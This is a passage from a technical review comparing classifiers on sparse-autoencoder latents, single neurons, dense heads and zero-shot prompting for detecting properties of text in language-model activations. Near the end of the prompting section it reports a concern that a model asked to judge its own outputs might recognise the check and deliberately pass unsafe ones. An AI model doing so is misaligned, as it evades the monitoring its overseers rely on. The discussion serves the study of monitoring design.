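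Her explanation involves the "Rashomon set", all the models that predict about as well as the best one. If this set is large, and if every complex model has a simple one that makes almost the same predictions, then the set probably contains a simple model. Noise makes the set larger. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) explains why, in steps that Rudin and colleagues summarise. Random variation in the outcomes makes measured error less stable, so complex models overfit. An analyst who notices this switches to a simpler class of models, where a larger share are about equally good.

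Other evidence from tabular data suggests that interpretable models sometimes perform slightly worse. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) reports an AUC of 0.917 for a black box and 0.900 for an interpretable additive model. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) describes a comparison on 16 pharmaceutical tasks in which opaque models were only slightly more accurate.

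Rudin's position also has limits that matter for feature classifiers. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning*, accept that accuracy almost always trades off against sparsity, especially in very small models, and deny only that interpretability and sparsity are the same thing. For images, Rudin prefers a network that compares parts of a picture with parts of training pictures, which doesn't require a short list of named concepts. The 2021 survey cites the concept bottleneck models of Koh and colleagues among methods that keep their accuracy, but this fits the models' results on knee X-rays better than their results on birds. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, restricts the argument further, to problems with noisy outcomes. She notes that complex neural networks dominate vision and language, where the input usually determines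 the label. For example, a photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair.

The argument therefore applies only partly to dense representations. It starts from columns that already mean something, such as a person's age or number of late payments. A dense representation has no such columns, so the builder has to construct named features first, and that step can lose information before anyone chooses between a simple and a complex formula. The assumption that every complex model has a simple counterpart with similar predictions is also doubtful. If the best dense head depends on directions outside the 16 that the features provide, a classifier on those features may be unable to approximate its predictions.

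Dense representations allow many equally good models, because when there are more activations than labelled examples, infinitely many dense heads usually fit the training data perfectly. One that also works on new data may need only a few named features. This is more plausible for a noisy outcome, such as which customers will leave within a month, than for one that the text determines almost completely. Rudin's work is a good reason to build the feature classifier and compare it with the dense head, but not to assume that the two will perform equally well.

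### Ways to regain flexibility

The simplest remedy is to add features. In *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou (2022) built concept classifiers on top of pretrained image networks. On CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they reached 52.0% accuracy with 170 labelled concepts and 60.0% with 527 concepts that they specified in words. The source of the concepts changed as well as their number, so the gain is not purely due to the larger number. Adding concepts also makes the classifier longer, since 527 concepts and 100 classes allow up to 52,700 weights.

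A dictionary trained for the task can add relevant features without making the formula longer. Lamsiyah and colleagues report that choosing specialised training text, and giving more weight to badly reconstructed examples, helps an SAE represent rare concepts. However, descriptions from a public dictionary don't apply to the new one, so every latent must be described and checked again.

Trees and interaction terms help when the features contain the answer but a weighted sum cannot express it. A tree handles the cancelled-order example with two questions and four leaves. But the number of possible interactions grows quickly, and 16 features already form 120 pairs. In *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (2026), the best-ranked method in the comparison, an additive model with pairwise interactions, needed 3,273 table entries. A compact alternative with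 14 to 28 times fewer components than the larger models closed much of the accuracy gap but remained slightly less accurate.

*Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes training the final layer to match an opaque model's predictions as well as the labels. This may lead to better weights without adding anything for a person to read. But a linear layer on k linear concepts still has only k directions, so imitation cannot recover a signal that the concepts do not contain.

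The most powerful remedy is a side channel, which passes unnamed information directly to the final prediction. Yuksekgonul and colleagues call their version a hybrid post-hoc concept bottleneck model. They first fit a sparse linear classifier g to the concept scores and freeze it. They then fit a linear residual r to the full representation, so that the total score is

s = g(c) + r(h)

The residual recovers most of the lost performance. The table shows accuracy for the CIFAR100 and bird results and AUC for the two skin results.

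| Task | Concepts | Original model | Concepts only | With residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR100 | 170 | 0.701 | 0.520 | 0.680 |
| Bird species | 112 | 0.612 | 0.588 | 0.610 |
| Skin lesions (HAM10000) | 8 | 0.963 | 0.947 | 0.962 |
| Melanoma (ISIC) | 8 | 0.821 | 0.736 | 0.801 |

On an animal dataset with an incomplete list of concepts, *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) reports an even larger gain of more than 23 percentage points over models restricted to those concepts.

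Adding the residual makes the classifier less readable. If g has weights w and r has weights u, the hybrid is a dense head with weights Aᵀw + u. Since u can be any vector, the hybrid can match any dense head, whatever the concept weights are. Fitting and freezing the concept weights first keeps the residual from replacing what they already explain. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found that the residual mostly changed predictions that were wrong, but they acknowledge that it may dominate when the concepts are insufficient. On CIFAR100, a 16-point gain means that the residual changed the answer for at least 16% of the images, and the concept weights cannot explain those changes.

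A residual does not make the model easier to correct either. *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) tested the same kind of hybrid on datasets where post-hoc models had responded poorly to corrected concept scores. The residual improved average performance slightly but did not make corrections significantly more effective. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) points out that a model can learn to ignore the concepts if the side channel is trained together with them, and recommends randomly switching off parts of the side channel during training.

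Debot and Marra (2025), in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models*, measure how much a model's predictions depend on its side channel. They replace the side channel's output with a value that does not depend on the input, and the score is the fraction of predictions that stay the same. Models trained only for accuracy scored low, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient. Debot and Marra then added a training penalty for differences between the predictions with and without the side channel. In a linear model that predicts whether a celebrity looks young, the penalty moved most of the weight from unnamed units to concepts such as "gray hair", and accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%.

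The penalty worked less well when the concepts were sufficient but the formula was too simple. In one task, the model had to add two handwritten digits, using the digits' identities as its concepts. Models limited to a linear formula over these concepts were accurate only when they relied on the side channel. Debot and Marra solved this by improving how a rule-based model learned its rules. The model then reached nearly perfect accuracy with almost no reliance on unnamed information.

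## How much accuracy is lost when the features come from a language model?

A text classifier that uses 100 SAE latents is typically about two percentage points less accurate than a dense head. The loss is about six points with 20 latents and about 26 with one. These figures are averages over the eight language models that Delisle and Tan (2026) tested on four tasks in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*. Earlier results ranged from a clear advantage for latents to lower accuracy than the dense head on almost every dataset. Much of this disagreement comes from pooling, because some studies used latents from the whole text but gave the dense head only the last token.

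### The first comparisons

Bricken and colleagues published their comparison in October 2024 and described it as preliminary. They used their detectors for prompts about biological weapons, built on a small 18-layer language model and on Claude 3 Sonnet. For each model, they trained on synthetic prompts, used one synthetic set to choose the regularisation strength, and tested on several other synthetic sets and one set written by people.

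Max-pooled latents matched or slightly beat raw activations on the synthetic prompts, but not on the human-written prompts, which are the better guide to real use. On the human-written prompts, using only the last token worked better than max-pooling in the small model, and raw activations slightly outperformed latents in Claude 3 Sonnet. Bricken and colleagues called raw activations a strong baseline and thought they might be preferable when performance matters more than the particular benefits of latents.

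Decision trees, by contrast, did better on latents than on raw activations, although logistic regression beat both. This makes sense because a tree checks one input at a time. A single latent may indicate something as definite as whether a prompt mentions a dangerous pathogen, which a single entry of a dense vector rarely does. Someone who has already decided to use a tree therefore has a reason to train it on latents, even if nobody will inspect the tree.

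Where the latents performed worse, Bricken and colleagues could close the gap by adding the SAE's reconstruction error, the part of the activation vector that the latents fail to rebuild. They trained a separate logistic regression on the error, added its predicted probability to the feature classifier as one uninterpretable input alongside the latents, and refitted the weights.

A classifier on e alone did about as well as one on the latents or on the raw activations, which is surprising if e holds only what the dictionary missed. Bricken and colleagues suggested an explanation but did not investigate further. The L1 penalty in SAE training shrinks the latents' values, so a little of each latent's direction stays behind in e. For example, if the refund direction has a strength of 10 and its latent has a value of only 9, then e still contains one unit of that direction, and a classifier can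 compensate with a large weight. If this is right, the accuracy of the classifier on e is a poor measure of how much the dictionary missed.

*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* reported a more favourable result in February 2025. The tasks were detecting jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's safety training), harmful prompts, and toxic text in five languages. The classifiers on latents reached a macro F1 (the average of the F1 scores for each class) above 0.8. They often beat both baseline classifiers, a dense head on the last token and a classifier on word counts that gives rare words more weight. When the training and test data were both in English, F1 for detecting toxic text could exceed 0.99.

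Two design choices limit what these results show about short, readable classifiers. The latents were summed over every token of the text, while the dense head used only the last token. The classifiers also used the whole dictionary of between 16,000 and 131,000 latents, although the dense vectors in these models have only 2,304 or 3,584 entries. Keeping only the 20 or 50 strongest latents at each token sometimes worked slightly better than using them all, but different tokens activate different latents, so the classifier still needs many weights. The results show that the latents preserve the information needed for these tasks, but not that a handful of latents would be enough.

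### A test on 113 tasks

Kantamneni and colleagues ran the largest comparison, also in February 2025. Their 113 yes-or-no tasks ranged from easy ones, such as whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", to hard ones, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The texts were 5 to 1,024 tokens long. The main experiments used Gemma 2 9B and at most 1,024 training examples per task, and the team repeated the core experiments on Llama 3.1 8B. Both kinds of classifier used only the last token.

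The feature classifiers were logistic regressions on 16 or 128 latents, chosen by mean difference from dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and a million. Five methods competed with them on the raw activations:

- logistic regression with an L2 penalty
- logistic regression on the few directions in which the activations vary most
- nearest neighbours, which classifies a text by the labels of the most similar training texts
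- XGBoost, which adds up many small decision trees
- a small neural network

Each of the five classifiers had ten possible settings. Logistic regression, a plain linear head, was most often the best of the five.

Kantamneni and colleagues had many SAE classifiers to choose from, and they used a procedure they call the "quiver of arrows" to avoid reporting whichever happened to do best on the test set. For each task, they picked the dense method with the highest validation AUC and recorded its test AUC. Then they added the SAE classifiers to the options, picked again the same way, and recorded the new test AUC. The difference between the two test AUCs measures how much a practitioner gains by having SAEs available.

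Adding SAE classifiers to the options can lower test performance. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.93 on validation data and 0.92 on the test set, while an SAE classifier scores 0.94 and 0.90. A practitioner who chooses by validation score switches to the SAE classifier and loses 0.02 on the test set. Validation data favoured an SAE classifier on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAEs slightly lowered the mean test AUC.

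The procedure has a small bias against SAEs, because each extra candidate adds a chance that a lucky validation score will select a worse classifier. But the dense heads also did better when Kantamneni and colleagues compared the best SAE classifier directly with the best baseline. A more serious concern is that they used layer 20 for every task because the dense baselines did best there. If a concept is spread over fifty latents at layer 20 but only two at layer 14, using layer 20 reduces the accuracy of a classifier limited to 16 latents much more than that of a dense head, which can combine any number of weak signals. However, they also used test scores to choose which dictionaries and values of k to carry forward, which helps SAEs a little.

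The results for 16 latents may also be slightly too low, because the mean-difference rule favours latents with large activations. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, report that rescaling the latents first improved performance in Kantamneni and colleagues' experiments when k, the number of latents, was below 32. Rescaling is unnecessary for larger k, so it would not change the results for 128 latents.

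Better SAE dictionaries might eventually close the gap, but progress up to the end of 2024 was slow. Kantamneni and colleagues compared eight SAE designs published between October 2023 and December 2024, using classifiers with 16 latents. The newer designs did slightly better on average, but the trend was not statistically significant.

### Scarce, unbalanced and mislabelled data

Kantamneni and colleagues hoped that the small set of meaningful inputs from SAEs would help when a dense head has too little to learn from, though they did not expect SAEs to have an advantage with plentiful, balanced data. They tested this in three ways: cutting the training set to as few as two examples, varying the share of positive examples from 5% to 95%, and flipping up to half of the training labels at random. Adding SAEs did not improve the average result at any level of scarcity or imbalance.

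With very few examples, most methods scored perfectly on the validation data, and the team broke ties by choosing the SAE classifier. At those sizes, the experiment was therefore close to a direct comparison between SAE classifiers and classifiers on dense representations, and the SAE latents still gave no improvement. This is probably because the builder has to choose the latents using the same few labels.

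The "quiver" cannot work when labels are flipped, because the validation labels are wrong too. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore compared logistic regression on the activations with a single SAE classifier that used 128 latents. The SAE classifier scored higher on many datasets but lower on average, and its performance fell more as the noise increased.

Data can also be scarce in only one class. For example, a company may have thousands of ordinary messages but three examples of a new type of fraud. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested this situation on spam emails and dishonest answers with 13 types of classifier, including some trained on 1,024 latents. With one to ten spam examples, training on all 1,750 legitimate emails instead of only as many as there were spam emails raised the AUC of the five best classifiers by 0.045 on average. These averages combine classifiers on interpretable features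 with classifiers on dense representations, so they don't show which group needs fewer positive examples. Using every available negative example is simple and helps with either group.

### The three win rates

Using only the last token puts latents at a disadvantage, because many relevant ones are active only earlier in the text. Kantamneni and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with pooling, in three steps:

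- When both kinds used only the last token, the SAE classifiers won on 2.2% of the datasets.
- When the latents were max-pooled over the whole text and the dense baseline still used the last token, they won on 19.6%.
- When each side could choose between the last token and pooling, and the dense side could use attention pooling, they won on 8.7%.

In attention pooling, described earlier, the head learns how much each token should count. A researcher who stopped at the second step would have reported that pooling made latents win about nine times as often, although more than half of that increase came from a weak baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that a weak baseline also explains the results of Bricken and colleagues, who max-pooled the raw activations for their comparison, which works poorly on dense vectors. Alternatively, the prompts about biological weapons may belong to the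 minority of tasks on which latents really are better.

The three percentages are based on few datasets. The paper mentions a random sample of 60, but its results table lists 46, and the percentages match one, nine and four out of 46. The table also shows how much the effect of pooling varies by task. The AUCs below are for classifiers that use 128 latents from the 16,000-latent dictionary, and the last row is the average over all 46 datasets.

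| Task | Dense, last token | Latents, last token | Latents, max-pooled | Dense, attention-pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this tweet hate speech? | 0.722 | 0.674 | 0.788 | 0.812 |
| Does this tweet express happiness? | 0.787 | 0.759 | 0.853 | 0.851 |
| Is this place in Manhattan? | 0.780 | 0.745 | 0.805 | 0.872 |
| Is this answer to a practical question right? | 0.885 | 0.854 | 0.790 | 0.903 |
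| Are these two sentences logically unrelated? | 0.856 | 0.807 | 0.742 | 0.844 |
| Average of 46 datasets | 0.934 | 0.919 | 0.924 | 0.940 |

Max-pooling raised the latents' scores on the tweets, where a single word anywhere can reveal the answer. It lowered them on the last two tasks, where the answer depends on how the parts of the text relate. A maximum records that a feature occurred, but not what it occurred with. The network has often combined the parts by the last token. Attention pooling did well on both types of task because training can put most of the weight on one token or spread it over many.

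A low win rate can also go with a small loss. On average, the attention-pooled head led the max-pooled latents by only 0.016, so the latents put one or two more in every hundred pairs of a positive and a negative example in the wrong order. On 21 of the 46 datasets, the ordinary dense head already scored at least 0.99, so no rival could beat it by more than 0.01. The loss can be much larger on the hard tasks, and was 0.11 for judging practical answers.

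### Are a thousand latents still inspectable?

Tillman and Mossing (2025), two researchers at OpenAI, then reported better results for latents in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*. They used a version of GPT-4o and an SAE with 512,000 latents, and trained classifiers to detect positive film reviews, wrong answers to difficult factual questions, and harassment and violence in expert-labelled passages. Max-pooled latents generally did better than a dense head on the last token.

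The exception was film reviews, where the max-pooled latents did worse than the dense head when there was little training data. Tillman and Mossing think that the last token contains most of the information about sentiment and that the other tokens mainly add noise. SAE classifiers that used only the last token did better on the reviews than max-pooled ones, which supports this explanation.

Tillman and Mossing's dense heads did not include attention pooling. Taking the maximum or the mean of the raw activations did not help. They got a stronger dense head by adding a question to the end of each passage, such as whether it contains harassment, and training the head on the last token of the extended text. With plenty of training data, this head did about as well as the max-pooled latents, and with little data it did better. Combining the question with latents brought no substantial further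 gain. Tillman and Mossing suggest that the question makes the network gather the relevant evidence at the last token, while max-pooling collects it from all the tokens directly. If so, latents beat the plain head mainly because they could use the whole text. Adding the question means the model has to process extra text for every passage.

The best SAE classifiers used about 1,000 latents, which is only 0.2% of the dictionary but still a long formula. For comparison, a dense head on Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 weights.

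A person can inspect a classifier with 1,000 latents to explain a single score, but reviewing the whole classifier is much harder. Someone who wants to know why one message got a high score can sort the latents by their contributions and read the top ten, which is enough if those ten account for most of the score. Approving the classifier before use requires checking all 1,000 descriptions, which takes more than 33 hours at two minutes each. Some of the descriptions will also be wrong. If each has a 95% chance of being right, a classifier with 10 latents has about a 60% chance of containing no wrong descriptions, while one with 1,000 latents will contain about 50.

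Performance did not depend much on the exact number of latents. For harassment, 10 latents were competitive when Tillman and Mossing used all their training data. A builder can treat 1,000 latents as an upper limit and test how many can be removed before the score drops noticeably.

### Accuracy with 1, 20 and 100 latents

Kantamneni and colleagues varied the number of latents, k, from 1 to 512 and found that the AUC rose steadily with k on almost every task. On a few tasks it jumped at a particular k, which is expected when an important latent ranks low in the selection. Some tasks need only one latent. Single latents reached an AUC of 0.999 for the phrase "living room" and 0.943 for recognising the names of basketball players, but only 0.830 for recognising actors. Tyagi and Heimersheim note that the gains taper off at around 512 latents.

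Delisle and Tan's figures are the easiest to interpret because both kinds of classifier used the same pooling, the mean over the first 64 tokens. Two of the tasks were to classify film reviews and Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. The other two were to sort news stories into four topics and short messages into six emotions. Delisle and Tan used up to 2,000 training examples per class and chose latents by mutual information. They averaged the results over five separately trained SAEs per model, so one unusually good or bad dictionary has little effect. The table gives the average accuracy over the four tasks, in per cent.

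| Model | 1 latent | 20 latents | 100 latents | Full activation | 20 latents, last token only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 59.1 | 75.1 | 79.0 | 80.0 | 63.5 |
| Pythia-160M | 55.6 | 73.7 | 77.8 | 79.2 | 55.9 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 56.4 | 78.8 | 82.6 | 83.9 | 65.1 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 59.7 | 79.0 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 66.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.2 | 79.4 | 83.3 | 86.4 | 71.2 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 58.2 | 78.9 | 82.0 | 86.2 | 67.7 |
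| Gemma-2-2B | 59.2 | 80.5 | 83.9 | 86.0 | 71.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 62.7 | 79.8 | 83.9 | 86.4 | 69.1 |

The scores for one latent are low partly because a single number can separate two classes well, but not four topics or six emotions. The number of classes also matters with 20 latents. For Gemma 2 9B, accuracy was about 90% on both kinds of review, 79% on news topics and 59% on emotions.

The choice of pooling method mattered more than going from 20 latents to 100. Using the mean over tokens instead of the last token improved the 20-latent classifiers by 8 to 18 points, depending on the model, while adding 80 latents improved them by only 3 to 4 points.

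With 100 latents, the loss was 1.0 to 1.4 points in the three smallest models and 2.1 to 4.2 points in the others. One possible reason is that 100 latents cover a smaller part of a larger model's activation space. GPT-2 has 768 activations per token and Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096. All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so the loss could be greater in the much larger models of 2026.

The dictionaries also had only four times as many latents as the model has activations, and Delisle and Tan trained each one on just 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text. OpenAI trained its SAE on 136 billion tokens before further training on conversations. A better dictionary might reduce the loss of accuracy.

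*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* is mainly about a different flaw in these dictionaries. In many models, a few extremely large values account for most of the variance in the activations, and the SAE uses some of its latents to reproduce them. When Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training the SAE, the average accuracy with 20 latents changed by less than one point in every model. This flaw therefore does not explain why accuracy is lower with the latents than with the full activation.

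High accuracy with few latents does not prove that the latents are meaningful. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with some parts fixed at random values or kept close to their random starting points. On a standard set of classification tasks with few latents, these SAEs scored 0.69, compared with 0.72 for normal SAEs. This is probably because, in a dictionary of more than 70,000 latents, some will correlate with almost any label even if their directions are arbitrary, and choosing latents by their fit to the labels will find them. Delisle and Tan found that 20 latents chosen at random gave about 47% accuracy, compared with roughly 78% for 20 chosen using the labels. Much of a small feature classifier's accuracy may therefore come from the search through the dictionary, and less from what the SAE learned.

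### Why the studies disagree

The table lists the main differences between the five comparisons.

| Study | Pooling of latents | Strongest dense rival | Number of latents | Result for latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | Maximum or last token | Logistic regression, pooled or last token | Not fixed, L1 penalty | About level on synthetic prompts, slightly behind on human-written ones |
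| *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* | Sum | Logistic regression, last token | Whole dictionary | Often ahead |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | Last token or maximum | Best of five methods, or attention pooling | 16 or 128 | Behind on most datasets |
| Tillman and Mossing | Maximum | Last token after an added question | About 1,000 | Generally ahead of the plain head, about level with the stronger one |
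| Delisle and Tan | Mean | Logistic regression, mean | 1, 20 or 100 | Behind by about 26, 6 and 2 points |

Latents did best against dense heads that saw only the last token, but this can't fully explain why studies reached different conclusions. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* and the study by Kantamneni and colleagues both tested pooled latents and still disagreed. They think it matters how the baseline is built, but argue that nobody can attribute the whole difference to it without a study that holds the model, data, feature selection and classifier fixed.

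The studies also differ in how many latents they used. The two most favourable studies used about 1,000 latents or the whole dictionary, while Kantamneni and colleagues used at most 128 in their main comparisons. Since accuracy usually rises with the number of latents, the favourable results come from the classifiers that are hardest to interpret. Binarisation probably matters less, since it lowered the scores when Kantamneni and colleagues tried it. However, they thresholded the maximum over all tokens instead of the sum, so this was not an exact replication.

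The choice of tasks probably explains part of the remaining difference in results. The favourable studies mostly looked for harmful content, such as toxic language, harassment or questions about pathogens, which a single phrase can reveal. Max-pooled latents also beat the ordinary dense head on hate speech in Kantamneni and colleagues' data. But that collection also contains many tasks that require judging whether an answer is right or how two sentences relate, and the pooled latents fell furthest behind the dense head on those. A company that wants to flag abusive messages can therefore expect to lose less accuracy than one that wants to detect incorrect answers.

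The best way to pool latents is uncertain. *AbsTopK* (2025) reports that the mean worked slightly better than the maximum on 35 tasks, with texts cut to 128 tokens. In Kantamneni and colleagues' table, the maximum did better than the mean on most datasets. Text length may explain the difference, because their texts could be eight times as long and the mean works less well on longer texts.

The comparison with attention-pooled heads is not fully matched either, because Kantamneni and colleagues used attention pooling only for the dense heads and pooled the latents with fixed rules such as the maximum. Bricken and colleagues suggested in 2024 that attention pooling might improve both kinds of classifier, so some of the remaining gap could be due to pooling.

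## How good is a detector assembled without labelled training data?

The classifiers compared so far used labelled examples to select features and to fit weights. A builder can make a detector without labels by reading descriptions of features, picking the ones that suit the task and adding up their activations. Shone and Dunlap tested this with single neurons. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or similarity search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Such a detector is most useful when nobody has examples yet. A company that hears of a new refund fraud can describe it the same day, but may wait months for a hundred confirmed cases.

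### Choosing neurons by reading about them

Shone and Dunlap, both at Anthropic, used open-weight models in which each neuron has one fixed output vector. When a neuron fires, the network multiplies that vector by the activation and adds the result to the residual stream, the running total that passes from layer to layer. A reader can therefore examine both what makes a neuron fire and what it adds. Shone and Dunlap had either a Claude agent or a similarity search pick neurons using their descriptions, their top-activating passages and the J-lens, a readout of the output vector.

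Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 neurons from which to build a detector. In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a small language model to describe neurons, and published a description of every neuron in the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The descriptions scored about as well as a human expert's on automated metrics.

The J-lens covers the output side. Elie, in *J-space, open models*, explains the measurement behind it: nudge the activations at one layer, record how the final layer moves in response, and average over many positions and prompts. The average is a matrix J for that layer. For a neuron with output vector v,

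token scores = U J v

where U is the matrix that turns final activations into a score for each possible next token. If the highest scores belong to "refund" and "reimburse", the neuron probably has to do with refunds, whatever its automatic description. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers, which makes it easier to combine neurons from different layers in one detector.

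The builder also has to check the sign of the activations, which can be negative in these models. A negative activation adds the opposite vector, −v. The neuron for "John" described earlier promotes that name only through its negative activations, so a detector that kept only positive values would miss it.

Keyword search misses a message such as "You'll be hearing from my solicitor", which has none of the usual complaint words. Similarity search, which ranks messages by how close their vectors are to a query's vector, can wrongly flag a polite question about how to complain. Neurons do better than both, probably because the network has already processed each word in context by the middle layers. But harmful text is a favourable test for neurons, as it was for SAE latents, and judging whether an answer is correct would probably be harder.

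### What a detector loses without fitted weights

The simplest way to combine neurons without labels is to rescale each one to the same spread and take the average. This gives a misnamed neuron as much influence as a good one. Suppose a builder picks n neurons, of which m respond to complaints and the rest are irrelevant. If the activations are independent and normally distributed, and each good neuron's average is one standard deviation higher on complaints than on other messages, then

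AUC = Φ( m / √(2n) )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Four good neurons alone give an AUC of 0.92. Adding one irrelevant neuron lowers it to 0.90, and adding four lowers it to 0.84. With enough labels, logistic regression would give the irrelevant neurons weights near zero and recover most of the loss. Real activations are neither independent nor normal, but the example shows why wrong descriptions do more damage here than in a trained feature classifier.

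Other evidence suggests that a detector chosen by description is weak mainly because it lacks labels, not because it uses neurons. *Weak Labels Suffice to Read Out Event Response Patterns* (2026) compared neurons, the residual stream and the attention module's output as features from the last layer of three multimodal models, using the same data and fitting method each time. Neurons had an AUC 1.4 to 2.3 percentage points higher than the residual stream, and also beat the attention output. The task was to find events in video and the method used weak labels, so the result may not carry over to text.

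A detector assembled without labelled training data still needs a few labels before anyone relies on it. A company can set the threshold without labels, for example by flagging the top 5% of last month's messages if it expects about 5% to be complaints. But somebody has to read some of the flagged messages to check whether they are complaints, and some of the unflagged ones to check for complaints the detector missed.

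### Asking a language model directly

The other obvious option is zero-shot prompting, which means describing the category to a language model and asking whether a message belongs to it, without giving any examples. Tillman and Mossing asked their version of GPT-4o whether each passage contained, for example, violence, and told it to answer "Yes" or "No". They scored each passage by the difference between the model's logits for the two words (the numbers it turns into next-word probabilities), so they could rank passages and compute an AUC.

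This was a strong baseline, and Tillman and Mossing recommend it when running costs are not a concern. With enough training data, however, dense heads and classifiers on SAE latents could outperform it. The gap was largest for detecting wrong answers to difficult factual questions. On that task the model was judging its own answers, and its activations probably contained signs of uncertainty that were missing from its "Yes" or "No".

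Tillman and Mossing put between 1 and 32 labelled examples in the prompt and saw no benefit. On harassment and violence, more examples tended to make the results worse. The passages were often hundreds of tokens long, so the extra length may have been the problem. Training a dense head on the model's activations after the question was a better use of scarce labels.

They also tested a method that finds a direction in the activations and uses labels only to decide which end counts as positive. It prompts the model with the question for each passage, takes the differences between the resulting vectors for all pairs of passages, and finds the direction along which these differences vary most. The method never did better than the model's own answers, and it saves no work because it needs the same prompt.

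Tillman and Mossing think their zero-shot scores are probably too low, because they put little effort into wording the prompts and did not let the model reason before answering. Two other comparisons also favoured trained heads over prompted models. On WildGuard, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) reports an F1 of 0.869 for a linear head with 5,377 parameters, better than much larger prompted models such as GPT-4o mini. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) found that linear heads tracked persuasion in conversations at least as well as prompting did. The models in all three studies are now old. Current ones would answer more accurately, but they would also supply better activations to a dense head, so it is unclear whether prompting or trained heads would gain more.

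Running cost is a clearer disadvantage of prompting. If the prompt names the category before the message, the model has to process the whole message again for every category. Tillman and Mossing found that putting the question only at the end worked almost as well, and it lets all the categories share one pass over the message. For a message of T tokens, N categories and q tokens per question, the two costs are

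question before and after: N (T + q)

question after only: T + N q

Asking ten 30-token questions, one per category, about a 1,000-token message takes 10,300 tokens if the message is processed again for each question, compared with 1,300 if it is processed once. A neuron detector or a plain dense head adds almost no computation if the model has already processed the message for another purpose, such as replying to it. Otherwise, these detectors also need one pass over the message. The running-time comparison in *How Do LLMs Persuade?* assumes that the model has already processed the message.

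A reviewer can also inspect a neuron detector's score, which splits into one term per neuron, by looking up each neuron. A prompted model can write reasons for its verdict, but they may not be the ones that produced it. Tillman and Mossing raise a further concern for monitoring advanced AI: a model asked to judge its own outputs might recognise the question and deliberately pass unsafe ones. A detector that adds no text to the input gives the model no such question to recognise.

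### When labels change the answer

The number of labels a trained classifier needs to overtake prompting varies widely. *Detecting Churn Intent in Customer Chatbots* (2026) summarises several earlier studies. Fine-tuned models, whose training adjusts the network itself, needed about 100 labelled examples on average to match prompted models, but could need thousands to do better on yes-or-no tasks. In a setting with 189 training examples, logistic regression on sentence embeddings (a dense head) was more accurate than every prompted model tested and used a small fraction of the energy.

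Tillman and Mossing's data give a rough upper limit on how many positive examples a trained classifier needs to overtake the prompted model at detecting harmful content. Judging by the 80/20 split, their training set had about 600 positive examples of harassment and 900 of violence, so any trained classifier that overtook the prompted model on these tasks needed no more than that.

A builder without human labels can also train a dense head on labelled examples written by a language model. Checkervarty (2026), in *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, did this for three properties of conversations, using activations from Gemma 3 27B and between 10 and 590 synthetic examples. The table shows the results when the prompt described the kinds of conversation in the test data. The middle column gives the number of examples after which doubling the data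 added no more than 0.01 to the AUC. The last column gives the median number of examples needed for half the total improvement, across all learning curves for that property.

| Property | Examples until gains level off | Examples for half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| The situation is high-stakes | 110–170 | 22 |
| The reply could harm a person | 110–350 for three of four generating models | 22 |
| The reply follows the instruction | 350 or more | 164 |

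These figures show when more data stops helping, but they don't show how much data a head needs to outperform prompting or a neuron detector. Checkervarty also used a separate labelled set to decide when to stop training the heads.

The properties needed different amounts of data because some cover more varied cases. About 7 to 11 synthetic examples of any single kind of conversation were enough for half the gain on that kind, whichever property the head was detecting. Training on examples of one high-stakes situation transferred almost fully to the others, but training on examples of one way to ignore an instruction, such as refusing without reason, helped much less with another, such as embellishing a text. When the prompt gave only a definition and one contrasting pair, the average AUC for following instructions was 0.71 even with 590 examples.

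Neurons picked by description probably have the same difficulty with broad categories. A few neurons may be enough to detect "mentions a weapon", but detecting "fails to do what the user asked" would take neurons for every kind of failure, and the builder would have to think of each kind in advance.

### The dispute over naming neurons

Building a detector this way assumes that a short description can tell the builder what a neuron responds to. Researchers disagreed sharply about this in late 2026. In October, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron) in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.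 Cammarata attributes the change to better tools and newer models.

The estimate comes from preliminary audits and depends on how weak an activation can be and still count. That cutoff also determines what a detector flags, so even a neuron that responds mainly to one topic can need a carefully chosen threshold. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic but also responds weakly to other voyages and steam engines. With a high threshold it detects mentions of the Titanic, but lowering the threshold makes it also flag a history of the railways.

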